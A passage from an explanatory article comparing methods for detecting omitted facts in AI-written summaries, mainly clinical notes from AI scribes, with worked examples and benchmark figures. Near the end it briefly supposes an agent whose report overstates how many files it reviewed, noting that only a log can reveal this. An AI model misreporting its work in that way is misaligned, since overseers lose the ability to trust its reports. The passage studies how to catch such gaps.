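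The list of facts alone provides only part of the benefit. On a smaller set of pairs, an ordinary judge scored 0.570 on omissions. It scored 0.634 when given the list but still asked for one overall score, and 0.786 when asked for a separate verdict on each fact in a simpler version of the pipeline.

Averaging those verdicts discards much of the information. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. The difference is small because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes the total. A threshold on the average caught 7.6% of omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%.

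The pipeline may have an unfair advantage because its method resembles the one the benchmark's builders used. A separate fact-checking recipe with its own prompts ranked pairs about as well, which partly answers this concern. A physician who didn't know which judge had given which verdict also agreed with the pipeline on all ten notes where it disagreed with the best ordinary judge. But the physician was one of the researchers, and ten notes is a small sample.

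Even these methods give little assurance about a note that passes. Suppose that one note in six has an omission that matters, which is the cautious estimate from the audits, and that the benchmark's detection rates hold. Out of 600 notes, 100 have such an omission. The pipeline flags about 25 of those and 13 or 14 of the others, so nearly two thirds of its flags are right. But 75 of the 562 notes that pass (13%) still have such an omission, compared with 17% of notes before the check. For the single prompt, the figure is 12%.

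But the rates don't hold on real notes. When the researchers ran both methods on 261 notes from commercial scribes, the pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of those without one. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of those false alarms may be real omissions that the earlier audit missed. After the researchers lowered the single prompt's flagging threshold, it flagged 32.2% of the notes with a verified omission and 5.2% of those without one. A hospital would therefore need to set the threshold using its own notes.

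In an experiment that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of planted omissions. They caught about the same share of planted factual errors, so unlike the judges, they didn't find omissions harder to catch than errors.

### A worked example

Here is a short invented consultation about the blood pressure tablet:

> The doctor said that the patient's blood pressure was 152 over 94 and that she should start the tablet, 5 mg every morning. She asked whether it was safe with her kidney disease. He said that her potassium had been normal last week, so she could start now, but that the tablet could raise it and she must have another blood test in a week. He would see her again in three months. She said her headaches had been better lately, and that she had come by bus.

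An AI scribe writes this note:

> Kidney disease, potassium normal last week. BP 152/94. Start tablet, 5 mg every morning. Review in three months.

Every statement in the note is true, so a faithfulness check passes it. The pipeline would first list the facts in the consultation and then grade them. Under the rubric that Fox and colleagues wrote, a fact is critical if losing it could change what a clinician does or remove a safeguard. It is supporting if losing it only weakens the record, and peripheral if losing it has no plausible clinical consequence. Grading by that rubric might give this result:

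| Fact from the consultation | Importance | In the note? |
|---|---|---|
| The patient has kidney disease | Critical | Yes |
| Her potassium was normal last week | Critical | Yes |
| She should start the tablet, 5 mg every morning | Critical | Yes |
| She needs another blood test in a week | Critical | No |
| Her blood pressure was 152 over 94 | Supporting | Yes |
| The doctor will see her in three months | Supporting | Yes |
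| Her headaches have been better | Supporting | No |
| She came by bus | Peripheral | No |

The note contains five of the eight facts. One of the three missing facts is critical, so the pipeline flags the note and reports the missing fact, "needs another blood test in a week", along with the doctor's words from the transcript. The clinician can add it in seconds.

If the scribe had included the blood test and left out the blood pressure reading, the note would still contain five of the eight facts, but it would pass under the rule because no critical fact would be missing. Both notes would get the same percentage score, so the score alone wouldn't show that only one of them omits a critical fact.

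The result depends on the list, because no later step would look for the repeat blood test if the model left it off. In a test by Chen and colleagues, models saw 15 words and a rule such as "contains a double letter". They were better at judging each word separately (F1 scores of 0.60 to 0.77, depending on the model's size) than at writing out all the words that fit (0.26 to 0.48). These models answered without reasoning, and the gap almost vanished when GPT-5.1 could reason first. The 646 facts recovered out of 650 also suggest that a carefully checked list can be nearly complete, at least for consultations like those in the benchmark.

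### When the fact survives in the wrong place

Suppose the scribe puts "tablet can raise potassium, repeat test in a week" in a paragraph about the patient's history, while the plan at the end lists only the tablet and the three-month review. The pipeline checks whether the note contains the repeat test, and it does, so the pipeline doesn't flag an omission. But a nurse who books tests from the plan won't book this one.

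The pipeline flagged none of the 57 benchmark notes in which a restatement survived, and the single prompt flagged four. Every judge in the main model family did about as badly. In 55 of the 61 such pairs in the full collection, the surviving statement was under a different heading from the deleted one.

A judge that passes these notes is partly right, because a reader who goes through the whole note will find the fact. The omission matters when someone uses only the section that leaves the fact out. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, which in the example would show that the plan lacks the repeat test. They haven't tested this, and without a rule for which facts belong in which section, the check would flag every sensible decision not to repeat something.

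### Changing the source and watching the summary

COVERAGE-TRACE, the method proposed by Karkehabadi and colleagues, detects omissions using a language model's token probabilities rather than a judge's opinion. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, so it can calculate how likely a finished summary is, given its source. COVERAGE-TRACE changes one fact in the source, leaves the summary alone and calculates the likelihood again. The likelihood should fall if the summary contains the original fact, because the summary no longer matches the source, and should change little if the summary omits it.

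For a summary S of T tokens and a source X, the average log-likelihood is

> ℓ(S | X) = (1/T) × the sum of log p(each token, given X and the tokens before it)

If X′ is the altered source, the effect of the change is

> Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

A small Δ suggests an omission. The method can also average Δ over up to three replacements, so the result depends less on any one of them.

If we change "kidney disease" to "liver disease" in the tablet passage from the start, the average log-likelihood of summary A, which mentions kidney disease, might fall from −1.20 to −1.45, giving a Δ of 0.25. Summary B doesn't mention kidney disease, so its average might fall from −1.30 to −1.31, a Δ of 0.01. (These numbers are invented.) Summary B therefore probably omits the warning.

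The researchers tested this on 80 pairs of summaries from QMSum, a collection of meeting transcripts. One summary in each pair contained a chosen fact and the other omitted it. The fact was a qualification in 24 pairs, so the test covers caveats more directly than most tests do. They report AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen summary with the omission gets a higher omission score than a randomly chosen one without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

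| Test | AUROC across four open models |
|---|---|
| One replacement for the fact | 0.713–0.779 |
| Average over all available replacements | 0.764–0.825 |
| Replacements assigned to the wrong facts | 0.533–0.553 |
| Fact deleted from the source | 0.731–0.787 |
| Unrelated text deleted | 0.493–0.527 |
| One replacement, adjusted for paraphrases | 0.591–0.624 |

The best of the other methods, a program that checks whether the summary implies the fact, scored 0.640. Several of those methods were simplified versions, so the comparison may favour COVERAGE-TRACE.

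The method worked less well when the wrong facts were replaced, which shows that it responds to the chosen fact and not to just any change in the source. Deleting the fact worked about as well as replacing it, so users may not need to invent plausible alternatives.

The main weakness is that much of the score seems to come from shared wording. The researchers reworded the fact without changing its meaning, measured how much that alone changed the likelihood, and subtracted that change, which left little of the signal. A summary that expresses a caveat in different words could therefore appear to omit it.

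Because the formula averages over all T tokens, a fact that affects five tokens moves the score about ten times less in a 500-token summary than in a 50-token one. A threshold that works for short summaries may therefore miss facts in long ones.

COVERAGE-TRACE needs the probability of each token in a text that the user supplies. An ordinary chat window doesn't show these probabilities, but they don't have to come from the model that wrote the summary. In the experiment, open models scored summaries they hadn't written, so a hospital could check a commercial scribe's notes with an open model on its own computers. The hospital would still have to specify which facts to test.

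### Learning importance from old summaries

Lin and colleagues built OmitEHR to choose those facts automatically. They used the notes from 5,000 hospital admissions, which contained 2.9 million sentences, and the summary a clinician had written of each stay. GPT-5-mini labelled every sentence in the notes as stated in the summary, indirectly related to it or absent from it. They then trained a much smaller model to predict from the notes alone which sentences the clinician had used.

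To check a new AI summary, OmitEHR ranks all the sentences in the patient's notes and keeps the top 100. A language model checks whether the summary covers each one, and OmitEHR shows the clinician any that the summary leaves out. If the sentence about the repeat blood test from the example ranked high enough, the clinician would see it.

On 750 new admissions, the small model ranked sentences slightly better than GPT-5-mini did, with an AUROC of 0.828 against 0.806. However, GPT-5-mini also produced the labels used to score both models, and those labels agreed only moderately with two clinicians' labels (0.41 and 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement).

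The clinicians' review of the flagged sentences is better evidence. Two clinicians looked at ten possible omissions from each of 25 AI summaries without knowing which method had flagged them, OmitEHR or a version that used GPT-5-mini to judge importance.

| | OmitEHR | GPT-5-mini judging importance |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by at least one clinician | 56.4% | 33.2% |
| Confirmed by both | 28.4% | 6.8% |
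| Summaries with at least one omission that both confirmed | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

OmitEHR found about 5.6 omissions per summary that at least one clinician thought important, against 3.3 for the alternative. The clinicians may have been too willing to agree that a sentence was an important omission, because the test included no sentences that were already in the summary or clearly unimportant. That would inflate both figures, but it doesn't explain the difference between them.

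A check took 17.7 to 19.5 seconds and cost $0.03 to $0.13, depending on the language model. Having a language model judge the importance of every sentence cost about six times as much. The language model's cost stays roughly constant as a record grows, since it always checks 100 sentences.

That limit can also cause OmitEHR to miss omissions. About 220 sentences per admission are labeled as at least indirectly related to the clinician's summary, so many of them will fall outside the top 100 that OmitEHR checks. The clinicians reviewed only what it flagged, not the full records, so the test shows that many of its flags are useful but doesn't measure what share of omissions it finds.

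OmitEHR also reproduces clinicians' habits. If doctors on a ward rarely write down that a drug needs a repeat blood test, because every colleague there knows it, the model will rank such sentences low even when the patient's next doctor doesn't know. A rubric written by experts could correct that habit, but more summaries from the same ward would reinforce it.

### What each method needs

All these methods need the source. They differ mainly in how they decide what matters.

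| Method | What decides importance | Access to a model | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple judge | The judge's own opinion | Text output | None |
| Pipeline | A written rubric | Text output | None for each note |
| Single prompt | The judge, following its instructions | Text output, with room to reason | None for each note, but complete notes to set the threshold |
| COVERAGE-TRACE | The user, who names the fact | Probability of each token | None, but someone must choose the facts |
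| OmitEHR | Clinicians' past choices | Text output and a trained ranking model | Thousands of existing summaries |

The published scores don't show which method is best. COVERAGE-TRACE scored 0.825 and the pipeline 0.795, but COVERAGE-TRACE was given the right fact to test, while the pipeline had to find it among dozens. OmitEHR's 0.828 measures how well it ranks sentences in the source, before it processes the summary.

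OmitEHR uses few enough resources that a hospital with years of its own summaries can run it on every new one. The pipeline suits a field without such a collection if someone can write a rubric. COVERAGE-TRACE is most useful when a developer has a short list of caveats that the output must include, such as the conditions in a drug's safety leaflet.

### When there is no source or log

None of these methods can find a silent omission without the source. A clinic that deletes its recordings once the notes are signed therefore can't use these methods to check the notes later. Even with the source, a comparison can't reveal a caveat that the source lacks, as when the source is an abstract that omits a caveat from the full paper.

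An ordinary chatbot answer often has no source to check it against, but a rubric can partly replace one. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted 13 kinds of medical error in chatbot answers, including the omission of a critical step, and found that rubrics often gave the flawed answer the same score as the original. In a separate test with false statements, criteria that named specific facts accounted for most of the detection, and broad ones such as completeness contributed little. A rubric that includes "mentions a blood test for people with kidney disease" can therefore catch that omission, while one that only requires the answer to be complete probably won't.

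When an agent reports on its work, the log serves as the source to check the report against. Without the log, nobody can tell whether the agent reviewed all 221 files or only 175, or find an instruction that compaction dropped.

Developers can make some omissions visible without detecting them. Fox and colleagues point out that a judge can't use the markers from AbsenceBench, because placing them requires knowing where the omissions are. But a program that prunes retrieved text has a record of every cut, so it could leave a short marker at each one, with a link to the deleted passage. The marker wouldn't show whether the missing sentence was about headaches or kidney disease, but the model could follow the link or warn the reader that it had seen only part of the document.
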